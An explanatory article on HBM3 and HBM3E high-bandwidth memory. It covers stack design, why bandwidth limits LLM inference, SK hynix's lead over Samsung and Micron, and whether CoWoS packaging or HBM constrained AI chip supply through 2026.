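# HBM3 and HBM3E: high-bandwidth memory as a bottleneck of the AI boom

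## What are HBM3 and HBM3E, and why do AI chips need them?

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is computer memory built as a stack of chips and placed directly beside a processor. It moves data to and from the processor many times faster than the memory in an ordinary server, and most of the chips that train and run large AI models depend on it. HBM3 and HBM3E are the generations that accompanied the AI boom. JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, published HBM3 in January 2022, and memory makers began announcing HBM3E, a faster version, in 2023. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM. Their customers include NVIDIA, which uses HBM in its H100, H200 and Blackwell GPUs (graphics processing units, now the usual processors for AI), and its rival AMD, which uses it in the MI300 series.

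### How a stack works

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) is the standard working memory of computers. It stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny capacitor accessed through a single transistor. This cell is so simple that billions fit on one die, a piece of silicon cut from a finished wafer. HBM uses much the same cells as DDR5, the DRAM in current servers and PCs, but it is faster because many more wires connect it to the processor.

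The bottom layer of an HBM stack is a base die, which holds interface and test circuitry. Eight or twelve DRAM dies usually lie on top of it, making an 8-high or 12-high stack. The dies are thin, about 30 micrometres each in SK hynix's first HBM3. Vertical copper connections called through-silicon vias (TSVs) run through them, and small metal joints link each layer to the next. A data request from the processor enters the base die and travels up the vias to the right layer, and the data returns the same way. An HBM3 die typically holds 2 GB, so a stack holds 16 or 24 GB. HBM3E dies of 3 GB raise that to 24 or 36 GB.

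Each stack exchanges data with the processor over 1,024 connections at once, compared with 64 for a DDR5 module. HBM3 divides the 1,024 connections into 16 independent 64-bit channels. The H100 has five stacks, so it needs 5,120 data wires, plus others for commands and power. An ordinary circuit board cannot carry wires that densely, so chip designers put the processor and the stacks side by side on an interposer, a layer with very fine wiring made with chip-making methods. The wires are only millimetres long, which also saves energy. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures NVIDIA's and AMD's processors, joins the parts in a process called chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS).

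Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that a processor can read or write each second. For one stack it follows from the width of the interface and the speed of each connection, or pin:

bandwidth in GB/s = number of data pins × speed per pin in Gb/s ÷ 8

An HBM3 stack has 1,024 data pins, each running at up to 6.4 Gb/s, so it delivers at most 1,024 × 6.4 ÷ 8 = 819 GB/s (dividing by eight converts bits to bytes). HBM3E has the same number of pins but runs them faster; at 9.6 Gb/s per pin, a stack delivers 1,229 GB/s, or about 1.2 TB/s. A DDR5 module running at HBM3's 6.4 Gb/s per pin delivers 51 GB/s, one-sixteenth of the HBM3 figure, because it has one-sixteenth as many data pins.

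### What the main AI chips carry

A chip's memory bandwidth depends on the number of stacks on its package and the speed at which the designer runs them. The table uses the designers' published specifications. AMD publishes its pin speeds, and those for NVIDIA's chips are calculated by dividing bandwidth by interface width.

| Chip | Memory type | Stacks | Capacity | Bandwidth | Speed per pin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
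| NVIDIA H100 (SXM) | HBM3 | 5 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 5.2 Gb/s |
| NVIDIA H200 | HBM3E | 6 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 6.3 Gb/s |
| NVIDIA B200 | HBM3E | 8 | 180 GB | 8 TB/s | 7.8 Gb/s |
| NVIDIA B300 | HBM3E | 8 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 7.8 Gb/s |
| AMD MI300X | HBM3 | 8 | 192 GB | 5.3 TB/s | 5.2 Gb/s |
| AMD MI325X | HBM3E | 8 | 256 GB | 6 TB/s | 6.0 Gb/s |

None of these chips runs its memory at the top speed of its generation. The H100's processor die has room for six stacks, but the product uses five (NVIDIA, 2022), and NVIDIA now lists its bandwidth as 3.35 TB/s. That is about 5.2 Gb/s per pin across 5,120 pins. At the full 6.4 Gb/s, the same five stacks would deliver 4.1 TB/s. According to AnandTech's *AMD Plans Massive Memory Instinct MI325X for Q4'24*, no accelerator had run HBM3 at 6.4 Gb/s by mid-2024, while SK hynix and Micron were aiming for 9.2 Gb/s with HBM3E and Samsung for 9.8 Gb/s.

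AMD (2024) described the MI300X as the first design with eight HBM3 stacks. Together they hold 192 GB, well over twice the capacity of the H100. AMD gives a pin speed of 5.2 Gb/s, which is no faster than the H100's, so the MI300X's higher bandwidth comes from its wider interface. AMD's *Instinct MI325X Datasheet* lists up to 256 GB of HBM3E for the successor.

Published memory capacities for the Blackwell chips differ. NVIDIA lists 1,440 GB for a DGX B200 server with eight GPUs, or 180 GB each, but gives 192 GB as the maximum for the Blackwell generation. The same comparison lists the B300, or Blackwell Ultra, at 288 GB in eight 12-high stacks, but NVIDIA (2025) lists only 2.1 TB for a server with eight of them, or about 263 GB each.

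The H200 comes closest to a controlled experiment on the value of memory. NVIDIA's specifications list the same peak arithmetic speed and maximum power for it as for the H100. The H200 has 43% more memory bandwidth and 76% more memory capacity, and NVIDIA sold it as a new product for language models.

### Why generating text depends on memory

A language model handles a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt in parallel. During decode, it produces its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each decode step needs the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The weights are far too large to stay on the processor die, so the chip reads them from HBM again at every step. It also rereads the KV cache, which holds the keys and values that the model computed for each earlier token and uses to relate the new token to the preceding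 text. The chip then adds one entry to the cache and repeats the process for the next token.

The chip does very little calculation on the data it reads. The usual measure is arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte read. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) applies the roofline model, in which the speed of a task is the lower of two limits: the chip's peak arithmetic rate, and its bandwidth multiplied by the task's arithmetic intensity. An H100 can perform about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations and read 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so a task must perform about 600 operations per byte to keep the arithmetic units busy. Decode for one user performs only two operations per 8-bit weight, a multiplication and an addition. By this estimate, the arithmetic units work at less than 1% of capacity.

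Reading from memory also uses a lot of energy. Patel and Singh cite figures for older chips, roughly the 45-nanometre class, in which fetching 64 bits from off-chip DRAM took 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules and a floating-point operation took only a few.

### A worked example

A model with 70 billion parameters and 8-bit weights needs 70 GB to store them. Each decode step must read all 70 GB from memory, so memory bandwidth caps the speed of text generation even if the chip's arithmetic gets faster. The H100's bandwidth of 3,350 GB/s, divided by 70 GB, allows at most 48 tokens a second for a single stream of text. The H200's 4,800 GB/s allows at most 69.

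Capacity comes in because the weights leave only 10 GB free on the H100, against 71 GB on the H200, and the KV cache has to fit in that space. The size of the cache is

2 × layers × key-value heads × size of each head × tokens × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for keys and values. For Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta with 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of size 128, this comes to about 0.33 MB per token at 16-bit precision. Patel and Singh calculate 1.3 GB for a context of about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB for 128,000. Leaving aside the working space that software needs, the H100 can hold seven of the short conversations and cannot hold a single long one. The H200 has room for 52 short ones or one long one. The long one is also slower, since each step now reads 113 GB and the ceiling on an H200 falls from 69 tokens a second to about 43.

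Operators seldom give a whole chip to one user. They process many users' requests in a batch, so the chip reads the weights once to produce a token for each user, but it must still read each user's KV cache separately. With seven short conversations, the H100 reads about 79 GB per step and can produce at most 295 tokens a second in total. With 52 conversations, the H200 reads 140 GB per step, so each step is slower, but it can produce almost 1,800 tokens a second in total. The H200's maximum output in this example is six times the H100's. Its bandwidth is only 1.4 times as high, so most of the gain comes from having room for more users.

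The actual speedup depends on the workload. For Llama 2 70B, whose KV cache is the same size per token, NVIDIA reports that an H200 running batches of 32 requests is 1.9 times as fast as an H100 running batches of 8. The requests had prompts of about 2,000 tokens and answers of 128, so much of the time probably went into prefill, where the H200's arithmetic units are no faster than the H100's.

### How far batching and model design relieve the pressure

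Batching increases total output but slows the response to each user. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) uses a mathematical model to estimate how fast eight chips with HBM3E can run Llama 3 70B. At a context of 4,000 tokens, a single user would receive 486 tokens a second. If operators served as many users as the memory could hold, the system would produce about 48,000 tokens a second in total, and each user would get 43. At a context of 128,000 tokens, the maximum total drops to 1,500 tokens a second because the caches of a few dozen users fill the memory.

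A larger batch raises arithmetic intensity, but each user's cache adds memory traffic that other users don't share, which limits the gain. If weights were the only traffic, about 300 users would be enough to keep an H100's arithmetic units busy with 8-bit numbers. At a batch of 32, Davies and colleagues calculate an intensity of about 42 operations per byte for Llama 3 405B and 90 for DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model. Both are far below the H100's threshold of about 600 and the B200's slightly higher one.

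Model designers have worked on the same problem by shrinking what the chip has to read. Llama 2 7B keeps separate keys and values for each attention head, while Llama 3 70B shares them among groups of heads. As a result, Patel and Singh calculate that the 70B model needs a 1.3 GB cache at 4,000 tokens, compared with 2.1 GB for the 7B model. DeepSeek's models compress keys and values further. But users and applications have moved to longer contexts at the same time, and smaller caches also make room for larger batches.

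Mixture-of-experts models use only a small part of their weights for any one token, which shifts the demand from bandwidth towards capacity. Li, Qu and colleagues (2025) note in *FengHuang* that DeepSeek-V3 leaves up to 95% of its parameters inactive during inference. The operator must still keep all 671 billion in memory, since the next token may need any of them. HBM capacity has grown much more slowly than processor speed. Li and colleagues calculate that the arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's chips per gigabyte of HBM rose about 34-fold between the V100 of 2017 and the GB200.

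Some chip companies instead store the model on the processor die itself, in SRAM, a faster but much bulkier kind of memory. Davies and colleagues modelled such a chip with 512 MB of capacity and 117 TB/s of bandwidth, far more bandwidth than any HBM design in the table. Holding just the weights of the 70-billion-parameter model would take 137 of these chips. The study found that DRAM-based designs produce more tokens per dollar and per watt.

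Prefill and training depend less on bandwidth than decode does. During prefill, a chip processing a 2,000-token prompt reads each weight once and uses it 2,000 times. It performs about 4,000 operations per byte of weights, so its arithmetic speed is the limit. Training is similar because the text already exists, so the chip can work on thousands of tokens together. Training still needs a lot of memory to hold the weights and the intermediate values used to adjust them. For Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Li and colleagues found that decode needs roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill. They add that sparse designs such as mixture-of-experts are making even prefill more limited by memory.

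### Does speed really follow bandwidth?

Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, tested whether a chip with eleven times the memory bandwidth generates text for one user eleven times as fast, as it would if reading the weights were all that mattered. The test used four NVIDIA GPUs: the L4 (300 GB/s), the L40S (864 GB/s), the A100 (2,039 GB/s) and the H100 (3,350 GB/s). The first two use GDDR graphics memory, and the other two use HBM. Chen ran three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with 16-bit weights, using a single stream and four context lengths from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens. Four of the 48 combinations, all on the L4, ran out of memory. For each of the other 44, Chen compared the median time of 30 decode steps with the theoretical minimum, which is the bytes of weights and cache divided by peak bandwidth.

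GPUs with faster memory used a smaller share of their peak bandwidth. With Qwen-2.5-7B at the shortest context, the L4 took 63 milliseconds per token against a theoretical minimum of 51, so it used 81% of its peak bandwidth. The L40S used 72% and the A100 31%. The H100 has eleven times the L4's bandwidth but was less than four times as fast. It took 17 milliseconds per token against a minimum of 4.6, which is 27% of its peak bandwidth.

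Chen attributes the shortfall to launch overhead. A decode step consists of nearly 300 small programs, called kernels, and the central processor has to start each one on the GPU. This takes about the same time on any GPU. On an L4, the memory reads are slow enough to hide the delay, but on an H100 they finish so quickly that the GPU sits idle until the next kernel starts. To test this explanation, Chen used CUDA Graphs, an NVIDIA feature that records the sequence of kernels once and replays it without launching each one separately. Over ten fresh sessions, this cut the H100's step from 14.8 to 11.8 milliseconds, making it 1.26 times as fast. The L4 gained only 3%.

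The result supports Chen's explanation, but the effect is too small to account for the whole gap. The replay removed 3 milliseconds of a gap of about 10, and the H100 still took more than two and a half times the theoretical minimum. In one diagram, Chen attributes roughly 11 milliseconds of each step to launches, which is hard to reconcile with a saving of 3. The rest of the gap may come from kernels too short to bring the memory up to full speed, or from the general-purpose PyTorch software that Chen used, but the experiment cannot separate these effects.

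A second test on the L4 confirms that memory is the limit. Chen reduced the weights from 16 bits to about 4, and with software suited to that chip, the step time fell from 62 to 17 milliseconds, close to the fourfold speedup expected if memory is the limit. With two other software packages, it fell only to 59 and 45 milliseconds, so smaller weights help only if the kernels handle them efficiently.

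These measurements are most relevant to a robot or a device that serves one user with a small model, and less relevant to the large services that buy most HBM. At a batch of four, the benefit of CUDA Graphs on the H100 shrank to 11% at the shortest context and 4% at the longest, because each launch started more work. Going from one stream to four lengthened the step by a quarter and more than tripled the total output. Chen did not measure batches above four, larger models or Blackwell chips, and commercial serving software already uses CUDA Graphs. Larger models should also come closer to the simple account. The 70-billion-parameter model in the worked example reads more than four times as many bytes per step as Qwen-2.5-7B did in Chen's tests, but has fewer than three times as many layers and so launches fewer than three times as many kernels.

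A service that splits a model over many chips has a different fixed delay, because the chips must exchange partial results several times in every layer. Davies and colleagues estimate that, with realistic delays for those exchanges, quadrupling memory bandwidth would about triple the speed for each user of Llama 3 405B.

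## Why did SK hynix lead Samsung and Micron?

SK hynix was the main supplier of HBM3 and HBM3E even though Samsung has long had more DRAM capacity. It was the first company to make HBM3, and it had NVIDIA as a customer before the AI boom began. Samsung's best HBM3E did not pass NVIDIA's tests until 2025. The dates are fairly clear, but the technical reasons for Samsung's delay are less so, because neither Samsung nor NVIDIA has published the test results.

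### From the first HBM chip to HBM3E

AMD began developing HBM in 2008 and brought in SK hynix as its memory partner. SK hynix built the first HBM chip in 2013, and AMD shipped the first graphics processors that used it in 2015. SK hynix's early lead did not last, as Samsung announced mass production of HBM2 in January 2016, months before SK hynix offered its own version. For 2022, the research firm TrendForce estimated market shares of 50% for SK hynix, 40% for Samsung and 10% for Micron, according to TechPowerUp's *HBM Supply Leader SK Hynix's Market Share to Exceed 50% in 2023*.

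SK hynix pulled ahead with HBM3. It announced in October 2021 that it had developed the memory, three months before JEDEC published the standard. In June 2022, SK hynix (2022) said that it had begun mass-producing HBM3 for NVIDIA's H100. DIGITIMES reported that NVIDIA had just finished evaluating the samples. SK hynix was therefore already producing HBM3 when demand took off after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. In 2023, TrendForce still counted it as the only company mass-producing HBM3.

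Competition was closer for HBM3E. Micron skipped HBM3 and announced volume production of 8-high HBM3E for the H200 on 26 February 2024, three weeks before SK hynix announced its own. SK hynix started mass production of a 12-high version in September 2024. Samsung had presented its HBM3E in October 2023 and a 12-high stack in February 2024, and planned to mass-produce the latter within months. These announcements put Samsung ahead of SK hynix, but NVIDIA had not yet accepted the product.

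### Two ways to join the layers

SK hynix and Samsung use different methods to join the dies in a stack. SK hynix uses mass reflow molded underfill (MR-MUF). It stacks the dies with tiny solder bumps between them, then heats the whole stack so that all the bumps melt and join the dies. It then forces a liquid compound into the gaps between the dies and hardens it.

Samsung uses thermal compression with a non-conductive film (TC-NCF). Samsung first covers the joining face of each die with a thin insulating film. A machine then presses the die onto the one below and heats it, which softens the film and lets the solder bumps push through and join. The film hardens around the joints, and the machine repeats the process for the next die.

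The methods differ in three respects:

- **Heat.** SK hynix's compound conducts heat better than the film, so heat escapes more easily from the middle of the stack. This matters because the capacitors in DRAM leak faster when hot. The memory must then refresh them more often, which uses power and takes time away from reading data.
- **Warpage.** Thin dies bend when heated. Samsung's machine holds each die flat while the solder sets, whereas a die in SK hynix's oven has more freedom to curl and pull its joints apart. The problem grows with taller stacks, because a 12-high stack has to fit in the same height as an 8-high one. SK hynix said in September 2024 that it had made the dies for its 12-high HBM3E 40% thinner and had improved its process to control the bending.
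- **Yield.** Soldering all the layers together is fast and puts little force on the dies. Pressing them on one by one takes longer, exposes the lower layers to repeated heat and pressure, and can trap film inside a joint. SK hynix's method has its own weakness, since the liquid can leave empty pockets in the narrow gaps.

Samsung defended the film as the better choice for tall stacks. When it announced its 12-high HBM3E, the company said it had reduced the gap between dies to 7 micrometres and eliminated voids.

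### Why small faults matter

One bad joint can ruin a whole stack, so small differences between processes matter more as stacks get taller. If each layer succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the share of good stacks with *n* layers is *pⁿ*. The figures below are illustrative and are not either company's yields.

| Success rate per layer | Good 8-high stacks | Good 12-high stacks |
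|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% |
| 97% | 78% | 69% |

A failed stack also wastes the good dies inside it. At a 99% yield per layer, a maker uses about 13.5 DRAM dies for each good 12-high stack. At 97%, it uses more than 17.

The real gap may have been much wider. In March 2024 Reuters reported analysts' estimates that 60–70% of SK hynix's HBM3 production was usable, compared with 10–20% of Samsung's. Neither company confirmed the estimates. If they were right and stacking caused all the losses in 8-high stacks, the success rate per layer would be about 94–96% at SK hynix and 75–82% at Samsung. Some of the losses probably had other causes, such as faults in the DRAM itself.

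Stack height remained a problem in the next generation, HBM4. NVIDIA reportedly asked Samsung and SK hynix to supply a larger share of 8-high stacks, for reasons including heat, packaging yield and the limited supply of memory (Wang, 2026, *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight*).

### Samsung's qualification at NVIDIA

NVIDIA tests each supplier's memory before it buys in volume, a process called qualification. On 24 May 2024 Reuters reported, citing unnamed people, that Samsung's HBM3 and HBM3E had not passed because of problems with heat and power consumption. Samsung had been trying to pass since 2023, and the results of failed tests on its 8-high and 12-high HBM3E came in that April. Samsung denied that its memory had failed for those reasons and said testing was going smoothly. In June, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, denied that Samsung had failed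 but said the engineering work was not finished.

Approval came in stages:

- **HBM3:** Reuters reported in July 2024 that NVIDIA had cleared Samsung's HBM3, but only for the H20, a weaker chip designed for China. SK hynix had been mass-producing HBM3 for NVIDIA for two years by then.
- **8-high HBM3E:** Reuters reported in August 2024 that this version had passed, while Samsung said that tests were continuing. Bloomberg later dated the approval to December 2024 and said that it was again for chips intended for China. The later date fits better with Samsung's own statements. In October 2024 the company acknowledged delays in its HBM3E business with a major customer, and at the end of that month it said only that it had completed an important phase of qualification.
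- **12-high HBM3E:** Korean newspapers reported NVIDIA's approval in September 2025, a year after SK hynix had started mass production of its version. Neither company announced a date. At the end of October, Samsung said that it was selling HBM3E to all related customers, which supports the reports.

AMD accepted Samsung's HBM3E before NVIDIA did. Reports of AMD adopting it appeared in the second quarter of 2025, according to Wccftech. Asia Business Daily later described Samsung as virtually the only supplier of 12-high HBM3E to AMD, although Micron had also announced that AMD was using its 12-high stacks. Samsung could therefore make a working product before NVIDIA approved it, but NVIDIA was by far the larger customer.

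### Which explanations have evidence?

The most common explanation for SK hynix's lead is its bonding method. This fits the reports of heat problems and the estimates of low yield at Samsung, which bonds its stacks with a film instead. Reuters reported in March 2024 that Samsung had ordered equipment for molded underfill, though Samsung denied that it would use SK hynix's method for HBM. But Micron also uses a film, and NVIDIA accepted its HBM3E in early 2024. NVIDIA eventually accepted Samsung's 12-high HBM3E too, without a switch to SK hynix's method. The film may have made production harder, but it did not prevent either company from making HBM3E that NVIDIA would accept.

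There is better evidence that the DRAM itself was at fault. Samsung built its HBM3E from dies made on its 1a process, while SK hynix and Micron used the newer 1b generation. A newer process generally lowers power consumption, and therefore heat, so Samsung's older one could explain both problems that Reuters described. In January 2025 Huang said that Samsung had to engineer a new design, and Samsung told investors that month that an improved HBM3E was on the way. These statements suggest that the fault went beyond assembly, though they do not identify it.

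Samsung's HBM4 suggests that DRAM design mattered more than bonding. Park (2026), in *Samsung's Second-Quarter HBM Share Jumps from 21% to 33%*, reports that Samsung moved to 1c DRAM for this generation, while its rivals kept the 1b DRAM they had used in HBM3E. By most accounts Samsung kept its film-based bonding, yet it went from last to first in NVIDIA's tests. The comparison is imperfect because Samsung also changed the base die, which it now makes in its own 4-nanometre process.

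SK hynix's early commitment to NVIDIA explains its lead in HBM3 well. In 2022 the company credited its close work with NVIDIA, and the speed of the launch supports that, since mass production began about seven months after SK hynix announced the memory. The relationship explains HBM3E less well, because Micron, which had never supplied HBM3, qualified its HBM3E at NVIDIA long before Samsung did. Micron trailed SK hynix because it started small. It had a tenth of the market in 2022, from an older generation of HBM, and no HBM3 to sell in the first year of the boom.

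The claim that Samsung neglected HBM has the weakest evidence. Korean newspapers have reported that Samsung cut back its HBM team in 2019 because it expected little growth. That could explain why its HBM3 came late, but Samsung had been early with HBM2 and still had about 40% of the market in 2022, so it had not abandoned the technology.

### How large was the lead?

*Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (Counterpoint Research, 2026) gives the longest recent series of market shares. *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026) confirms that these are shares of revenue.

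| Share of HBM revenue | SK hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 64% | 15% | 21% |
| Q3 2025 | 56% | 23% | 21% |
| Q4 2025 | 57% | 22% | 21% |
| Q1 2026 | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| Q2 2026 | 50% | 33% | 18% |

Other published figures differ slightly. Counterpoint also reported shares of shipments for the second quarter of 2025: 62% for SK hynix, 21% for Micron and 17% for Samsung. SK hynix quotes that 62% next to its 57% share of revenue in the third quarter, which makes its share appear to fall by five points. Its share of revenue fell by seven or eight points. Lapedus's *SK Hynix’ Lead Shrinks In DRAM, HBM* gives Counterpoint's earlier revenue shares for the third quarter: 57% for SK hynix, 22% for Samsung and 21% for Micron. The SK hynix and Samsung figures each differ by one point from those in the current table.

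Samsung's share of the HBM market had been about 40% in the third quarter of 2024, according to Wccftech's account of Counterpoint's data, but it fell by more than half in under a year. Samsung attributed weak HBM sales in early 2025 to export controls and to customers waiting for its improved HBM3E. Sales recovered quickly once more customers accepted that product. According to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Reclaims Top Spot in Global DRAM Market with 34.8% Share*, the research firm CFM calculated that Samsung shipped 85% more HBM, measured in bits, in the third quarter of 2025 than in the second.

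By the second quarter of 2025, Micron's share of HBM revenue had nearly caught up with its share of all DRAM revenue, at 21% and 22%. SK hynix had 64% of HBM revenue but only 39% of DRAM revenue, while Samsung had 15% of HBM revenue and 33% of DRAM revenue.

### Did the lead survive HBM4?

HBM4 doubles the number of data pins per stack to 2,048. NVIDIA also asked for faster pins than the makers had planned, which forced them to revise their designs, according to TrendForce's *2026 HBM Outlook* (2026). Samsung's HBM4 runs at 11.7 Gb/s per pin, Park reports, 22% faster than the top speed of HBM3E. With twice as many pins, one stack delivers about 3 TB/s, close to the bandwidth of an entire H100. In January 2026 TrendForce judged Samsung ahead in verification but expected SK hynix to keep the largest share through its supply contracts.

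Samsung began commercial shipments of HBM4 in February 2026. SK hynix had announced in September 2025 that it was ready for mass production, but TrendForce reported that problems with the data signals in its HBM4 then delayed qualification. SK hynix started mass-production shipments of 12-high HBM4 to NVIDIA at the end of June, according to industry sources cited in *SK Hynix reportedly starts Nvidia HBM4 shipments ahead of September ramp* (Wang, 2026). For the first time since HBM3, Samsung had reached volume shipments to NVIDIA before SK hynix.

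SK hynix still had 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, partly because HBM3E made up most of the market. Whether it kept first place in the third quarter is disputed. *Samsung Seen Overtaking SK hynix in Third-Quarter HBM Revenue* (Kwon, 2026) reports that the investment research firm Bernstein estimated Samsung's HBM revenue at $8.7 billion and SK hynix's at $7.6 billion. Bernstein derived these figures from exports from the Korean regions where each company produces or packages its HBM.

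The third-quarter result depends heavily on the second-quarter starting point. Bernstein's growth rates, 33% for Samsung and 11% for SK hynix, imply that the two were almost equal in the second quarter, with Samsung at about $6.5 billion and SK hynix at about $6.8 billion. By Counterpoint's market shares, SK hynix was 50% larger than Samsung in that quarter. Applying Bernstein's growth rates to Counterpoint's shares would leave SK hynix about 25% larger in the third quarter.

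Samsung itself made a more modest claim, that its share of HBM appeared to have reached its share of all DRAM (Kwon, 2026, *Samsung Says Next Year's HBM Is Sold Out*). TrendForce put that DRAM share at 37.8% (Park, 2026, *Third-Quarter DRAM Revenue Rises 24.5%*). With about 38% of HBM revenue, Samsung would be ahead of SK hynix only if Micron's share had risen from 18% a quarter earlier to more than 24%. SK hynix therefore probably remained slightly ahead, but no published count confirms this.

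Samsung was further along than SK hynix in the shift from HBM3E to HBM4. HBM4 made up about 60% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the third quarter, while SK hynix expected HBM4 to overtake HBM3E in its sales only in the fourth (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). In November 2026, Counterpoint forecast that Samsung would become the largest HBM supplier in 2027, according to ifeng's *Global DRAM Revenue Surges 369%* (2026). UBS expects Samsung to supply 41% of HBM bits that year and SK hynix 39%.

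## Has memory or packaging limited the supply of AI chips since 2023?

Packaging was the main limit from 2023 until early 2025, and memory became the main limit during 2025. A finished AI chip needs a processor die, a full set of HBM stacks and a slot on TSMC's packaging line, so the scarcest of the three determines how many chips designers can sell. TSMC named packaging as the problem in 2023. The evidence that memory later became the limit relies more on estimates, contracts and prices. By 2026, the shortage had spread from HBM to all types of DRAM.

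### How CoWoS works and what it wastes

TSMC assembles a CoWoS package in two stages. In the first, chip-on-wafer, it makes a 300 mm wafer of interposers, with fine wiring on top and through-silicon vias leading down from it. It solders tested processor dies and HBM stacks to the wiring on each interposer through thousands of tiny bumps, fills the gaps beneath them and covers everything with a moulding compound. It then grinds away the back of the wafer to expose the vias. In the second stage, on-substrate, TSMC cuts the wafer into units and solders each one to a substrate, a small board that links the package's dense connections to the coarser ones of a server's circuit board.

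NVIDIA's Blackwell chips have two large processor dies and need CoWoS-L, a newer version of CoWoS packaging. In the original version, CoWoS-S, the interposer is a single piece of silicon. In CoWoS-L, it is mostly an organic material, with small silicon bridges only where the wiring must be densest.

Larger packages use up packaging capacity faster than their area suggests. A 300 mm wafer with an unusable 3 mm rim fits 34 square interposers measuring 40 mm a side, but only 12 measuring 60 mm. The larger square has 2.25 times the area, which alone would cut the number per wafer by 56%, but the number falls by nearly two-thirds because large squares leave more empty space along the curved edge. TSMC can therefore process many more wafers and still deliver few extra chips if each new design is bigger.

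A packaging fault also destroys good memory, since TSMC cannot recover the stacks once it has soldered and encased them. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in its *Methodology* that 95–99% of CoWoS-S packages work, with a lower rate for CoWoS-L. At 95%, TSMC has to start about 1.05 million packages to deliver a million chips. If each chip has eight stacks, the failures waste about 420,000 stacks. At 90%, the loss is nearly 890,000, so a packaging problem can make a memory shortage worse.

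### Packaging was the first limit

In the *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said the company had no problem making enough processor dies for AI, but its CoWoS packaging capacity was "very tight" and it could not fill all its orders. Wei expected the pressure to ease towards the end of 2024, and the company said it would double CoWoS capacity that year.

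In September 2023, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, also said that the company was short of CoWoS, not AI chips, and was trying to meet about 80% of customers' needs (Shilov, *TSMC: Short Supply of HPC GPUs to Persist for 1.5 Years*, 2023). He blamed a sudden threefold rise in demand for CoWoS (TrendForce, *CoWoS Production Shortage, TSMC Expects Capacity Will Catch Up in 1.5 Years*, 2023). His statements are good evidence because TSMC had little reason to blame its own factories if its memory suppliers were at fault.

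TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity. Epoch AI estimates from trade reports that it was 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000–40,000 at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, and that it would reach 90,000–110,000 by the end of 2026. At the midpoints of these ranges, capacity grew 2.6-fold in 2024 and nearly doubled in 2025.

Memory was scarce in this period too. SK hynix said in May 2024 that it had sold all its HBM for that year and nearly all for 2025. But a product can sell out without being what limits chip supply. If memory makers can supply stacks for 100 chips and TSMC can package only 80, both may be sold out, but only more packaging would produce more chips.

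### How Epoch AI estimated the limits

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) presents the most detailed public attempt to find out which component was scarcest. It covers four US chip designers (NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon) in each quarter of 2024 and 2025.

The researchers first inferred the number of chips sold, mainly from company revenue and estimated prices. They then dated the demand for components earlier than the sales, because TSMC packages a chip about eight weeks before its designer sells it and finishes the processor die about ten weeks before. Two-thirds of the HBM and CoWoS for one quarter's sales therefore count towards the previous quarter. The researchers also added chips that designers had built but not sold, such as the roughly 700,000 H200s that NVIDIA reportedly held at the end of 2025.

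Next, they multiplied the number of chips by the components in each one and allowed for failures. For CoWoS the formula is

wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

The HBM estimate is the number of chips multiplied by the gigabytes in each and the price per gigabyte, then divided by the packaging yield. It is in dollars because the best figures for the whole HBM market are too. Micron put that market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

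Finally, the researchers compared demand with supply. They estimated logic supply by dividing TSMC's revenue from its 3 nm and 5 nm processes by the wafer price, then adjusting for other manufacturers. For CoWoS, they drew a straight line between the year-end capacities. For HBM, they divided a memory maker's HBM revenue by its market share. They ran the model 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

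By this method, Epoch AI found that the four designers took over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic. The detailed methodology gives slightly lower shares of 87%, 90% and 10%. It uses different assumptions about production times and unfinished chips. The quarterly estimates show when the pressure moved:

| Quarter | Four designers' share of CoWoS capacity | Four designers' share of HBM supply |
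|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Q4 2025 | 84% | 97% |

CoWoS packaging capacity was almost fully used until early 2025, close to the end of the year and a half that Liu had predicted the shortage would last. The shortage then eased as TSMC added capacity. The designers' share of HBM rose because Blackwell carries more memory per chip and because US export controls cut off most Chinese buyers.

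Other estimates support the annual totals. TrendForce put NVIDIA's share of the 2025 HBM market at 68%, against Epoch AI's 69%. The quarterly figures are less certain. The 97% figure depends on how much HBM NVIDIA held in unfinished chips and as parts not yet built into chips, which the company does not disclose.

### Does a high share prove a shortage?

The HBM share alone does not prove that memory was scarce. HBM has few uses outside AI, so the largest AI chip designers would buy most of it even if supply were plentiful. Epoch AI also measures HBM supply by the value of the HBM that makers sold, so the share shows how much of it these designers bought but doesn't show whether they wanted more. The CoWoS share is more informative because it compares demand with an estimate of what TSMC could have produced.

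AI chips used a small share of advanced logic production, but that doesn't necessarily mean logic was plentiful, because TSMC's advanced factories were busy with chips for phones and PCs. Epoch AI calls logic a softer constraint because AI chip designers could get more of it by outbidding the makers of those chips. Few others were buying HBM or CoWoS, so AI chip designers could get more of either only if suppliers built new production lines.

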